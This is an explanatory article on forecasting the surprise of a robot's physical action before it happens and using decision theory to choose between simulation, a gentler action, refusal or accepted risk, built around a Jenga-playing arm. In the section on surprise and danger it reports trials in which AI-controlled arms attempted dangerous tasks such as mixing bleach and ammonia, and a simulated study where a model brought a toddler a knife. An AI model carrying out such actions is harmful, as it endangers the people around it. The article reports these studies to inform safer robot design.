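# Estimating the surprise of a physical action before taking it, and choosing between simulation, a smaller action and accepted risk

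## What has to be decided before an unfamiliar physical action

Robots, vehicles and plant controllers that plan their own actions use a model to predict what each action will do. The model is never complete, and some actions take the machine outside the conditions it covers. The estimated surprise of a planned action is how far its outcome is expected to differ from the model's prediction. When the estimate is high, the controller can try the action in a simulator, carry out a slower or gentler version, refuse the action, or accept the risk and go ahead. Researchers in robotics, control engineering and machine learning have all studied this decision, usually one part at a time.

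A robot arm might be playing Jenga, in which players pull wooden blocks from a tower and stack them on top without toppling it. The arm is about to take a block from the middle, and the only free approach is from an angle it has rarely tried. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built a similar system with a Franka Research 3 arm, a wrist camera and a second camera facing the scene. They trained its model on 720 recorded attempts: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that never touched the tower. A tower can fall in far more than 90 ways, so the data doesn't cover most of them.

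### From proposal to routing

The chain starts with a proposed action, such as gripping a block and pulling it in a given direction at a given speed. A learned policy or a person can propose the action. In one of Seo and colleagues' tests, a human operator steered the arm remotely, and the later steps worked as they would have for a program.

Next, a world model, which is a learned model that takes a state and an action, predicts the result. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, break its work into three operations. An encoder compresses the camera image into a latent state, a short internal description of the scene. A dynamics model takes the latent state and the action and predicts the next latent state. A decoder turns the predicted state back into a picture. Repeating the second operation gives an imagined sequence in which the block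 slides out and the tower sways but stays up. *MEND* (2026) describes world models as a way to evaluate an action's consequences before taking it, and finds that errors in imagined scenes are concentrated in a small area. For the tower, that could mean one misplaced block in an otherwise accurate picture.

A world model's predicted sequence can look convincing and still be wrong. Hansen and Wang call this hallucination and trace it mainly to situations that the training data barely cover. The encoder may replace an unfamiliar scene with the nearest familiar one, so that a leaning tower appears straight. The dynamics model may predict much the same future whichever way the arm pulls. In a simulated driving task, Seo and colleagues trained their world model without data on cars entering one forbidden region. When the imagined car drove in, the model predicted that it would be back on safe ground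 a moment later. Because the model lacked data on the region, a controller that relied only on the predicted outcome would have let the car enter.

The prediction therefore needs a surprise score, a second number that estimates how unreliable the prediction is. Most scores try to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. The tower's reaction to a pull from the odd angle is uncertain in this way, since a few hundred attempts from that angle would remove most of the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. If a block sometimes catches on a rough patch, more attempts will show how often that happens but won't make the next pull more predictable.

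A common way to separate the two starts by training several models on the same data and comparing their predictions. The models agree on ordinary pulls from the front but extrapolate differently at the odd angle, which increases the spread among their predictions, called ensemble disagreement. A pull unlike anything in the training data is out of distribution. Seo and colleagues score the current state and action together, because the predicted state can look familiar even when the action leading to it does not. They also warn that a model can make wrong predictions well inside its training distribution, so a low score does not guarantee accuracy.

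The controller then compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is too strict, false alarms stop the arm from making pulls that would have gone well, and if it is too loose, the system misses dangerous ones. Seo and colleagues set theirs from recordings of familiar behaviour, since nobody can collect labelled examples of the unforeseen. That procedure limits how often the system flags familiar actions, but not how many dangerous unfamiliar actions it misses. Designers can also adjust the threshold. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026), which has an arm pull the middle block from a stack of three, tests a stricter setting with nominal coverage (roughly, the share of familiar transitions that should pass) of 0.90 and a more permissive one of 0.95.

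What happens after the comparison depends on the routing rule, the rule that sends an action to execution, simulation, reduced magnitude or refusal.

Execution means the arm pulls the block. Simulation means trying the pull in a model, where it has no physical effect. An engineer can write a simulator from the laws of mechanics and figures for the blocks' mass and friction, or train one on data. A world model is itself a trained simulator. If the doubt concerns the world model, running it again on the same pull adds little, so the second simulator has to contain information that the world model lacks. One candidate is a digital twin, a simulator kept up to date with data from one particular real system. Here it would be a model of this tower, corrected after every turn for the missing blocks and the current lean.

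The magnitude of a physical action is its speed, force, distance, dose or duration. For example, a robot arm removing a block from a tower could pull it out two millimetres, then use cameras to check the tower before continuing. A smaller action is not always safer, since even a slow pull can bring the tower down if the block carries the load above it.

If the arm refuses a planned action, it needs a backup action to take instead. It might let go and retreat, hold still, or turn to another block. The choice matters because a gripper halfway through a pull may be the only thing keeping the upper blocks in place. Seo and colleagues argue that detecting unfamiliar situations is of limited use by itself, because the robot still has no response to the warning. Their system computes a backup policy in advance, using imagined sequences to find actions that lead away from both known failures and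 unfamiliar situations. However, it can only let the operator's action through or replace it with the backup.

Every option leaves some residual risk, which is the chance and size of the harm that could still occur after the precaution is taken. A pull that succeeds in simulation may fail in reality, and a backup action may also go wrong. The choice depends on how much risk each option leaves and how much time and resources each precaution takes.

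### Why physical actions call for the check

A program that drafts a bad paragraph can delete it, but a robot's actions come with "inertia, momentum and irreversible effects", as the roboticist Vijay Kumar points out in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026). *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) sorts the irreversible effects into types: objects fall off tables beyond the arm's reach, loose grains scatter, overloaded motors burn out, wire bends for good and cloth tears. A simulator can store the complete state of the scene, try an action, search for a way to undo it and then restore the stored state exactly, which no real robot can do.

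To test how much irreversibility matters, Shaik and Venkataraman had a simulated arm learn to move objects around a table without resetting the scene between attempts. As they moved the goals closer to the table's edge, the share of runs that ended with an object permanently lost rose from 0.10 to 0.95. When they reset the scene before each attempt, the share stayed at zero. They then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but none were permanently lost. Because the shelf changed only whether the arm could recover from a mistake, the comparison isolates the effect of irreversibility, though only in simulation.

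Small risks also accumulate. If every action carries a chance ε of an irrecoverable result, the chance of avoiding such a result through t actions is (1 − ε)ᵗ. With a risk of 1 percent per pull, an arm has about a 37 percent chance of completing 100 pulls without such a result. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) note in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that ordinary errors add up too, since a robot that acts as intended 99 percent of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day.

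Work by Shaik and Venkataraman favours checking an action before the arm touches the block over letting the arm act and repairing the damage afterwards. They tested a safety shield that steps in before an irreversible failure. The shield could accurately predict whether a state was recoverable, but recovery was harder and worked mainly where the robot could still physically steer clear of the trap.

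Learning by trial is slow on real hardware as well, and it wears the hardware out. The company Robocurve ran 300 trials in which AI models controlled a pair of inexpensive robot arms. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, 25 of those trials ended because an arm overheated, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took a median of 107 seconds per trial on one task. At that pace, a hundred attempts at one unfamiliar pull would take about three hours, not counting the time to rebuild the tower.

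### Surprise and danger

A collapsed Jenga tower does little harm. The arm may be unable to undo the collapse, but a person can restack the blocks in a few minutes. If the blocks were glass, or a child's hand were beside them, the same pull would need far more caution, even with the same surprise score.

Novel actions can be harmless. Suppose the arm pushes a foam block, of a shape missing from its training data, across an empty table. The models in an ensemble may disagree widely about where the block will stop, but it will do no damage wherever it stops. A familiar action, meanwhile, can have a dangerous result. George Pappas, the senior author of the paper that Penn Engineering reports on, gives the example of a robot that may pour hot water into a mug but must not pour it onto someone's hand. The motion is nearly the same. A world model with plenty of pouring in its data could predict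 both pours accurately, and the surprise score would be low for both.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Low surprise score** | Pulling a loose block from the usual side | Pouring hot water where a hand is |
| **High surprise score** | Pushing an odd foam block across an empty table | Pulling from a new angle with a hand beside a glass tower |

Robocurve's trials were mostly ordinary motions made dangerous by the objects involved, such as inserting a screwdriver into a toaster, placing a power bank in a pot of water, or pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted 158 of 160 trials, excluding a task that involved stabbing a doll. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, put Claude models in control of a simulated robot in everyday scenes,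 and one of the models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The same models nearly always behaved safely when given the situations as written hypotheticals. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenes to provoke failures and caution that the rates do not carry over to real homes. Neither group computed a surprise score, but carrying a knife across a room is an easy movement to predict, so a score that tracks only the accuracy of such predictions would be unlikely to flag it.

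A routing rule therefore needs both the score and the stakes. Seo and colleagues' filter meets this need only partly. It uses a classifier trained on labelled examples to detect known failures and the uncertainty score to detect unfamiliar transitions, and it triggers a backup policy if it detects either. This covers the familiar but dangerous pull as long as similar failures appear in the data. But the filter treats every transition above the uncertainty threshold as a failure, whatever the transition could damage, so the foam block would trigger the backup policy just as the glass tower would. A rule that also weighed the stakes could allow the action on the foam block.

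### Surprise measured after acting

Researchers built robots that could detect surprise long before they tried to make robots predict it. In surprise-based learning, a method from 2008, a small modular robot sat in a box with four differently coloured walls and had no information about what its motor commands did. Its software wrote rules that linked a situation and a command to an expected change in sensor readings. After each movement, it compared the expected change with the new readings. If they didn't match, the software treated this as a surprise and split or refined the rule.

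The same comparison can also be used to detect errors. In *Error Detection and Surprise in Stochastic Robot Actions* (2015), Ku, Ruiken and colleagues had the mobile robot uBot-6 handle a 28-centimetre cube. They divided flipping it into reaching, grasping, lifting and placing, with a check after each stage, so that the robot could catch a slipped grasp before trying to place a cube it no longer held. They also distinguished rare outcomes from surprising ones. A good model of a six-sided die loaded to land nearly always on six gives a one some small probability, but doesn't include thirteen as a possible outcome. In the tower, a block that jams once in fifty pulls is a rare outcome, and a block that someone has glued in place is a surprising one. After a surprising outcome, uBot-6's software reset its estimate of the current situation and added the new transition to its stored models.

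This kind of surprise can be detected only afterward, and even then it doesn't reveal everything. In *Situation Awareness for Autonomous Agents*, Dahn, Fuchs and Gross used the gap between predicted and actual situations to detect when a robot had lost track of what mattered for its task. They concluded that surprise can show that a robot's picture of the situation was inadequate, but never that it was complete. The model makes no predictions about anything it leaves out, so there are none that could fail.

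Before the arm pulls, there is no outcome to compare with a prediction, so the score has to rest on indirect evidence, such as sparse data near the planned action or disagreement among models. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) describes an agent, Plan2Explore, that estimates how novel states would be before it visits them. In the paper's tests, it did better than a variant that could plan no more than one step beyond the states it had already recorded. Plan2Explore seeks out novel states to learn from them, but an arm in front of a tower can use the same kind of estimate to avoid them. Both uses have the blind spot that Dahn and colleagues identified. If a draught from a fan is pushing on the tower and none of the models in an ensemble has any input that reflects it, they can all make the same wrong prediction.

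## Theory of measuring surprise before the outcome is known

Formal definitions of surprise take an observed outcome as an input. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner analysed 18 of them in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022), and each also uses the circumstances that preceded the outcome and the agent's belief at the time. Before a robot arm pulls a block, it has only the circumstances and the belief, but it can still compute the average surprise to expect. For each outcome its model allows, it multiplies how surprising the outcome would be by the probability the model predicts for it, then adds the results. Errors in the model therefore carry over into the forecast.

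### Shannon, Bayesian and confidence-corrected surprise

Shannon surprise measures how improbable an outcome was. If the model gave outcome y the probability p(y | s, a) in state s after action a, then

Shannon surprise = −log₂ p(y | s, a)

and the result is in bits. A fall that the model rated at 0.5 brings 1 bit of surprise when it happens, and a fall rated at 0.01 brings 6.6 bits. For a continuous quantity such as the tower's lean, many models predict a bell curve. Shannon surprise then grows with the squared distance between the measurement and the predicted mean, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mutual Information Surprise*.

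An improbable outcome can be uninformative. Wang and colleagues give the example of a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. Every landing point is very improbable, yet someone who understands the board learns nothing from a throw. Bayesian surprise leaves such cases out. It starts from a belief, here a set of weights over possible models θ of the world. After the outcome, Bayes' rule gives new weights, and the measure is how far they moved:

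Bayesian surprise = Σ after(θ) × log₂ [after(θ) / before(θ)]

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the later belief and the earlier one. It is zero when the weights don't change, as with the dart. A glued block produces a large value if one of the models allowed for glue, because the jam shifts weight towards that model. If none did, the value can stay small because no model explains the jam better than the others. Wang and colleagues describe another weakness. After a lot of data, a single observation hardly changes the weights, however odd it is. Their example is the J particle, whose unusually long life would barely have changed physicists' beliefs about particle lifespans under standard updating.

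Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, wanted a measure that depends on how firmly the agent held its belief. They define commitment as the negative entropy of the belief, so a belief with nearly all its weight on one model has high commitment. Their confidence-corrected surprise compares the current belief with that of a naive observer, who gives every model equal weight and then updates on this one outcome:

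Confidence-corrected surprise = Σ before(θ) × log₂ [before(θ) / naive(θ)]

In one example, colleagues are waiting to hear which of four candidates will become chief executive. One colleague puts a weight of 0.75 on the model in which candidate 1 wins, and another has no opinion. Both give candidate 2 a probability of 0.25, so candidate 2's appointment has a Shannon surprise of 2 bits for each of them. The confidence-corrected surprise is larger for the first colleague, who had committed to a different result.

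Modirshanechi and colleagues sort definitions of surprise by how much of the belief they use, which also determines what a robot has to store. Squared error needs only a predicted value, and Shannon surprise needs only a predicted probability, so one model is enough for either. Bayesian and confidence-corrected surprise need the whole belief, which in practice means several models. They also sort the definitions by whether they measure failed prediction, information gained, a mismatch corrected for confidence, or evidence that the environment has changed. Bayes factor surprise, in the last group, is the outcome's probability under the agent's original belief, before any data, divided by its probability under the current belief.

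### What each definition becomes on average

Expected Shannon surprise is the entropy of the prediction:

H = Σ p(y) × [−log₂ p(y)]

An even chance of a fall has an entropy of 1 bit. A predicted chance of 0.01 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because the 6.6 bits of surprise from a fall are weighted by its probability of 0.01. Similarly, the expected squared error is the variance of the prediction. Neither measure distinguishes a pull whose outcome is inherently random from one the robot knows little about.

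Bayesian surprise can make that distinction, but as Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) note in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a robot can compute it only in retrospect. It has to observe the next state and then update its belief, which is expensive for a large neural network. Averaging removes both obstacles. By Bayes' rule,

after(θ) / before(θ) = p(y | θ) / p(y)

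where p(y) is the average prediction across the models. A model gains weight to the extent that it gave the outcome a higher probability than the average did. Substituting the right-hand ratio for the left-hand one, and averaging over the models and the outcomes they predict, gives an expression that contains no updated belief:

expected Bayesian surprise = H[average prediction] − average of H[each model's prediction]

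This quantity is the mutual information between the outcome and the model. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains it as how much knowing the model's parameters would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (2011) had already forecast it for untried actions, calling it predicted information gain, and compared the forecasts with the gains the agent went on to make.

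Moving one term across the equation gives the standard decomposition of uncertainty:

total entropy = mutual information (epistemic) + average entropy of the models (aleatoric)

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) makes this practical by approximating the full belief with M trained networks, each with weight 1/M. Caron and colleagues show that the mutual information for such an ensemble equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence among its members' predictions, a common measure of disagreement. This disagreement is therefore a forecast of Bayesian surprise, as long as the ensemble is a fair sample of the models consistent with the data.

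Bayes factor surprise cannot predict which action will be more surprising, because its expected value is 1 for every action as long as the current belief gives every possible outcome a nonzero probability. It is calculated by dividing an outcome's probability under the original belief by its probability under the current belief. Averaging over outcomes multiplies each ratio by the current probability, which cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of the original probabilities, which is 1.

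### Five models and one tower

Suppose an ensemble of five models predicts whether the tower will fall if the arm pulls from an odd angle. The table gives three possible sets of predictions.

| Predicted chance of a fall | Total entropy (bits) | Average entropy of members (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.98, 0.98, 0.5 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
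| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

When every model in the ensemble predicts a probability of 0.5 for each of the pull's two outcomes, the total entropy is at its maximum, and all of it is aleatoric.

The second set also averages 0.5, so its total entropy is again 1 bit. But a prediction of 0.02 or 0.98 has an entropy of 0.14 bits, so the average over the five members is (4 × 0.14 + 1) / 5, or 0.31 bits. The remaining 0.69 bits are epistemic. Two models are nearly certain of one outcome and two are nearly certain of the other, so a single real pull would discredit two of them. A robot that looked only at total entropy would treat this pull and the coin toss alike, although a trial or better information could resolve the disagreement about the pull.

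Wang and colleagues write Bayesian surprise with the later belief first, as above, while Modirshanechi and colleagues put the earlier belief first. If the tower falls in this example, the first order gives 0.69 bits and the second gives 1.47. The second value cannot be the epistemic share of the surprise, because the total is only 1 bit. Only the order with the later belief first averages to mutual information.

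Confidence-corrected surprise works less well as a forecast. It was designed to register how strongly an outcome contradicts a firm belief, and its average, taken in advance, is almost the same for a robot unsure which model is right as for one that is certain. With equal weights on the five models, the robot's current belief is the same as the naive observer's starting point, and the average is 1.47 bits. If the robot instead puts all its weight on one model that predicts 0.02, its mutual information drops to zero because it has no doubt about which model is right, but its average confidence-corrected surprise is still 1.46 bits.

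For the third set, suppose that the true chance of a fall is 0.6. All five models put it at 0.01, perhaps because none of their training data include a tower with a load on the middle block. Both the entropy and the mutual information are close to zero, so the pull looks routine. The Shannon surprise that the robot would really face, averaged over many such pulls, is

0.6 × 6.64 + 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 3.99 bits

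which is about fifty times the forecast of 0.08. Of those 3.99 bits, 0.97 are the entropy of the true odds, and the other 3.02 measure the divergence between the true odds and the prediction. The robot can't calculate that second part, since it doesn't know the true odds. Disagreement among models is a substitute for it, and here the substitute fails because the models share the error.

Even when the models differ, mutual information is an imperfect measure of ignorance. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that it measures divergence instead. For example, five models might give probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. An even spread over the whole range is arguably the best picture of knowing nothing about the tower, yet its mutual information is only 0.26 bits, well under half the value for the models that split into two confident camps.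 A threshold of 0.5 bits would stop the arm when the models split into camps but let it pull when they are evenly spread.

### Ensemble disagreement

The networks in an ensemble start training from different random values, and each often learns from its own resample of the data. Every network takes the current state and the proposed action and returns a bell curve over the next state. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) estimate both kinds of uncertainty from these curves, using the width of each curve for noise in the process and the disagreement between curves for lack of data. Seo and colleagues train one world model and then add an ensemble whose members only predict its next latent state, so the members need not be complete world models themselves.

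For continuous predictions, variances are easier to handle than entropies. The total variance is the average of the members' own variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose five models predict that the top of the tower will shift by 2, 2, 3, 3 and 10 millimetres, each with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. The variance of the means is 9.2 and the average variance from noise is 1. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) lists the variance across an ensemble as an approximation to Bayesian surprise. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) sets out when the approximation holds: each prediction has to be close to a bell curve, with roughly the same noise everywhere. Under those conditions the mutual information is at most about

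½ log₂(1 + 9.2 / 1) ≈ 1.68 bits

If the noise had a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, the means would still differ by the same amount, but the bound would fall to 0.86 bits. One real pull provides less evidence about which model is right when noise could explain the result. A score based only on the variance of the means would be the same in both cases.

The method assumes that the members make different errors where data are scarce. Frauenknecht and colleagues take epistemic uncertainty as a good indicator of the unknown gap between model and environment only "assuming sufficient model capacity". If the networks are too simple to represent how friction between blocks rises with load, every member will have the same fault, and extra data will only make the members agree more closely. Similarly, *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) notes that information gain is relative to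 the set of models that the learner can represent. Larger networks can represent more, but their uncertainty estimates may be less reliable, since *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* describes a collapse of epistemic uncertainty in large models.

### Density and distance

A density or distance score measures how close the planned action is to the training data and does not use the models' predictions. The engineer first converts every recorded state and action into features, such as block positions, grip angle and speed, or the internal features of a pretrained vision network. For a distance score, the controller measures how far the planned action is from the nearest recorded examples. For a density score, it fits a probability distribution to the recordings and takes the negative logarithm of the density at the planned action. A related method trains a network to compress and reconstruct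 familiar inputs, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

In an environment with only a few distinct states, counting is enough. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, had twelve people search for a goal image among ten other images, and they defined the novelty of a state from the number of earlier visits:

novelty = −log [(visits to this state + 1) / (visits to all states + 11)]

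The added numbers represent one imaginary visit to each of the 11 states. A state with 5 visits out of 5 has a novelty of 1.4 bits, and a state with 5 visits out of 500 has a novelty of 6.4 bits. A camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so Caron and colleagues describe methods that replace raw counts with pseudo-counts from a density model.

Their paper also compares how fast such scores fall with experience. A typical count-based score is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a given state and action, so halving it takes four times as many visits. For continuous dynamics, under assumptions about smoothness and the form of the prior belief, they derive a rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/α)) for information gain, where n is the amount of data, d is the number of input dimensions and α describes how smooth the dynamics are. With d = 8 and α = 2, halving the information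 gain takes 64 times as much data. On these assumptions, a robot whose state has many dimensions will keep getting high scores long after its first hundred pulls.

Unlike disagreement, density can flag the odd-angle pull even when all five models are wrong in the same way, because it depends only on the absence of similar data. But using it means assuming that actions with similar features have similar results. A loose block and a load-bearing one may look identical and be only a few millimetres apart. A tower of a new colour may be far from all the training images and still behave as before. Density also depends on the choice of units, so somebody has to decide whether ten degrees of grip angle count for more or less than ten millimetres per second.

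### Spread across samples from one model

A world model that generates futures at random can provide a surprise score with no further training. The controller feeds in the same state and action perhaps twenty times, with a different random seed each time, and measures how much the predicted futures vary.

That variation is the model's estimate of how random the outcome is. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) assigns zero epistemic uncertainty to a learner with a single predictive distribution, because the learner treats that distribution as exact. In the second row of the table, a robot with only the first model would get about two falls in every hundred samples, and those samples would not show that another training run had produced 0.98. Using the spread as a surprise score therefore assumes that the model has learned to make wider predictions where data are thin. Ordinary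 training rewards accurate predictions on the recorded data and does little to make predictions wider elsewhere.

The total spread of predictions also rises with noise in the outcomes. Caron and colleagues fitted an ensemble to a simple curve with plenty of data in a noisy middle region. The total entropy of the predictions peaked there, while the mutual information stayed low. When they made the noise equal everywhere, the two measures were high in similar regions. Total spread is a more reasonable substitute for mutual information when randomness is about the same for all actions. A block that sometimes catches on a rough patch breaks that condition, and a controller that relied on total spread would keep flagging it even after thousands of pulls.

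### Scoring the state and the action together

*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) distinguishes a density model, which gives the probability of a state, from a forward model, which gives the probability of the next state after a given state and action. An event can be unusual under one model but not the other. Xu and colleagues give the example of a missing fridge. Someone who comes home to find it gone is surprised, because seeing an empty space after opening the kitchen door contradicts their model. Someone who knew that the fridge was going for repair finds the kitchen just as novel but is not surprised.

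Scoring only the state before a planned action misses unusual combinations of state and action. Suppose the training data contain 300 pulls from the front of a full tower and 300 pulls from the side of a half-empty one. The full tower and the side pull are each familiar, but the arm has never pulled from the side of a full tower, and only a count of state–action pairs would show this. Scoring the predicted next state can also miss such combinations, since Seo and colleagues found that it can look familiar after an unfamiliar transition. Frauenknecht and colleagues instead trust a model only for state–action pairs with epistemic uncertainty below a threshold.

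Plans with several steps need a further check because small errors add up. A sequence of twenty short movements can stay inside the trusted region at every step and still end far from the prediction. Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore sum an uncertainty measure along the imagined sequence and cut the sequence off when the total passes a second threshold.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

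None of these scores has a natural threshold. Conformal prediction sets a threshold using familiar examples that the engineer has kept out of training. The engineer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, α, computes the score for each of the n held-out examples, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 19 held-out pulls and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th-lowest score, since 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three highest scores are 0.28, 0.31 and 0.44, the threshold is 0.31, and the controller flags any pull that scores above it. A new familiar pull, drawn in the same way as the other 19, is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10 percent. This holds regardless of the shape of the scores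 or the quality of the model. With α = 0.01, however, the threshold would be the 20th-lowest score, and there are only 19. A 1 percent rate requires at least 99 held-out pulls.

The bound is an average over all familiar pulls, so a filter can meet it even if it never flags pulls from the lower rows and constantly flags pulls from the top row. The bound also applies to each pull separately, so if alarms were independent, a game of 30 familiar pulls would have only about a 4 percent chance of having no false alarms.

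The pulls within one game are not independent, because they share the same lighting, camera position and gradually worsening lean. Two hundred movements from one recording therefore hold much less information than two hundred from separate recordings, and the equal-ranks argument does not apply to them. Seo and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole trajectories. They reduce each recorded trajectory to one number, a high quantile of its scores, and assume only that the trajectories are independent draws from the same source as the training data. A worn gripper or a new set of blocks would break that assumption. Adaptive versions of the method adjust the threshold as results come in.

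Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is guaranteed. Suppose a robot arm makes 1,000 pulls, of which 10 are unfamiliar. At a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the 990 familiar pulls produce about 99 false alarms. Even if the score flags all 10 unfamiliar pulls, roughly nine alarms in ten will be false. If each alarm triggers a minute of simulation, most of that time will go to pulls that didn't need it.

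Missed alarms have no such bound, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar pulls. If pulls on glued blocks all scored above 0.5, the threshold of 0.31 would catch every one. If their scores were distributed like those of familiar pulls, about 90 percent would pass, and if they all scored below 0.31, every one would pass. The 10 percent guarantee on familiar pulls holds in all three cases. A larger α lowers the threshold and may catch more unfamiliar pulls, but only those that score higher than some familiar ones. If five models all predict a 0.01 chance of a fall for an unfamiliar pull, their mutual information is zero, the lowest possible score, so any threshold that lets a familiar pull through also lets that pull through.

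## Theory of choosing between simulation, a smaller action and accepted risk

A threshold on the surprise score determines which actions are flagged, but not what to do about them. Decision theory combines the chance of harm, its size, and the time and resources each precaution takes into an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

### An invented example

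This example uses invented figures. A robot arm is considering a flagged pull on one block. The pull gains 10 points if it is benign and loses 200 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 5 percent. Not acting scores 0. Acting at once scores

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5

so the arm does slightly better by leaving the block alone.

The 5 percent chance of harm is distinct from the surprise score, and an engineer has to estimate it, for instance from records of how actions with similar scores turned out. If a quarter of those actions departed from the prediction and one in five of the departures did damage, the chance of harm would be 5 percent. The 200 points represent the stakes. For a foam block on an empty table, where the worst outcome might subtract 1 point, acting at once would score 9.45 with the same chance of harm.

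Suppose the arm can try the pull in a simulator first. The simulation costs 1 point in time and computing, catches 80 percent of harmful pulls and wrongly rejects 10 percent of benign ones. If the arm carries out only the pulls that pass, the score is

0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 200 − 1 = 8.55 − 2 − 1 = 5.55

The 2 points in the middle are the residual risk, because one proposed pull in a hundred still ends in harm. With a catch rate of only 20 percent, the residual risk rises to 8 points and the score falls to −0.45.

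The break-even catch rate c against not acting solves

8.55 − 10 × (1 − c) − 1 = 0

which gives c = 0.245, or about 25 percent. Against acting at once, the break-even rate is only 19.5 percent. A simulator that catches 20 percent of harmful pulls therefore looks marginally useful to an engineer who compares it with unprotected action, although leaving the block alone would be better than either.

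The best choice also changes with the chance of harm, p. Acting at once scores 10 − 210p, and simulating first, with the 80 percent catch rate, scores 8 − 49p. Acting is best below about 1.2 percent, simulation is best from there to about 16 percent, and refusal is best above that. A routing rule for this arm would need two thresholds. With a catch rate of 20 percent, simulation is not the best choice at any chance of harm.

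### When to stop computing

A controller could always run another simulation, but each one takes time. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald addressed this problem around 1991 in their work on metareasoning, which is reasoning about how much to reason. They treated each computation as an action whose value is the expected value of the action the agent will choose afterwards, minus the expected value of the action it would choose now, minus the loss caused by the delay. A computation that cannot change the agent's choice therefore has no value, even if it is accurate.

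In the example, the arm's best choice without a simulation is to do nothing, so the simulation is worth 6.55 points before any deduction for running it. If each second of delay took away 1 point, the simulation would be worth running only if it took less than about six and a half seconds. Delay does little harm while the tower is standing still. A car approaching a pedestrian has much less time, and the result of the same simulation could arrive too late to be useful.

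A second simulation is worth less than the first. After a pull has passed one simulation, its chance of harm is 0.01 / 0.865, or 1.16 percent, which is just below the level at which simulation is worthwhile. Acting now scores 7.57, while running a second simulator with the same overhead and catch rate scores 7.43, even if the two simulators' errors are independent. After a rejection, the chance of harm is about 30 percent, so refusing is clearly right even though most rejected pulls would have gone well.

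Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation, so Russell and Wefald used approximations, such as valuing each computation as if the agent had to act immediately after it. This can undervalue two simulations that would change the agent's choice only if it ran both.

### Shared blind spots

The catch rate has to hold for the actions the controller sends to the simulator, which are not a typical sample. Suppose an engineer tests a learned simulator on 70 harmful pulls. Sixty come from conditions that the training data cover well, and the simulator catches 54 of them. The other ten come from thinly covered conditions, and it catches 2. Overall it catches 56 of 70, or 80 percent.

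But the routing rule sends a pull to simulation when its surprise score is high, which usually means that the world model has few similar examples. If the simulator learned from the same data, it also has few similar examples, and most of the pulls it receives will come from thinly covered conditions, where its catch rate is 20 percent. Simulating those pulls is then worth −0.45, while an engineer who relied on the overall test result would expect 5.55.

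Some harmful pulls never reach the simulator, because every model in the ensemble makes the same mistake and the surprise score stays low. Simulating every pull would catch these only if the simulator made different mistakes. Suppose the score and the simulator each miss 20 percent of harmful pulls, and either can stop the arm. If their errors are independent, 4 percent of harmful pulls get past both, but if they miss the same pulls, 20 percent do, the same as with the score alone.

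Shared training data are the most obvious cause of overlap, but there are others. A simulator that starts from the world model's latent state inherits the encoder's errors, so it could simulate the wrong tower even if its mechanics were perfect. Two models built by different teams can also both lack information about the draught from a fan because they use the same camera, which doesn't detect it.

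A simulator is more likely to fail on different actions from the surprise score if it uses information the score lacks, such as force readings or recordings from other robots. A simulator written from physics also has gaps, for example if its author assumed that blocks never stick together, but those gaps may differ from the ones in the training data. Engineers can measure this overlap in failures by counting the harmful test actions that both the score and the simulator miss. Multiplying their separate miss rates gives the rate at which both miss only if their errors are independent.

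### When a smaller action helps

The arm could also pull half as far or half as fast. Suppose this halves the gain to 5 points and leaves the chance of harm at 5 percent. The score then depends on how the severity of the harm changes with the distance or speed of the pull.

| How harm depends on magnitude | Harm at half magnitude | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with the square | 50 | 2.25 |
| Grows in proportion | 100 | −0.25 |
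| Fixed size once the action begins | 200 | −5.25 |

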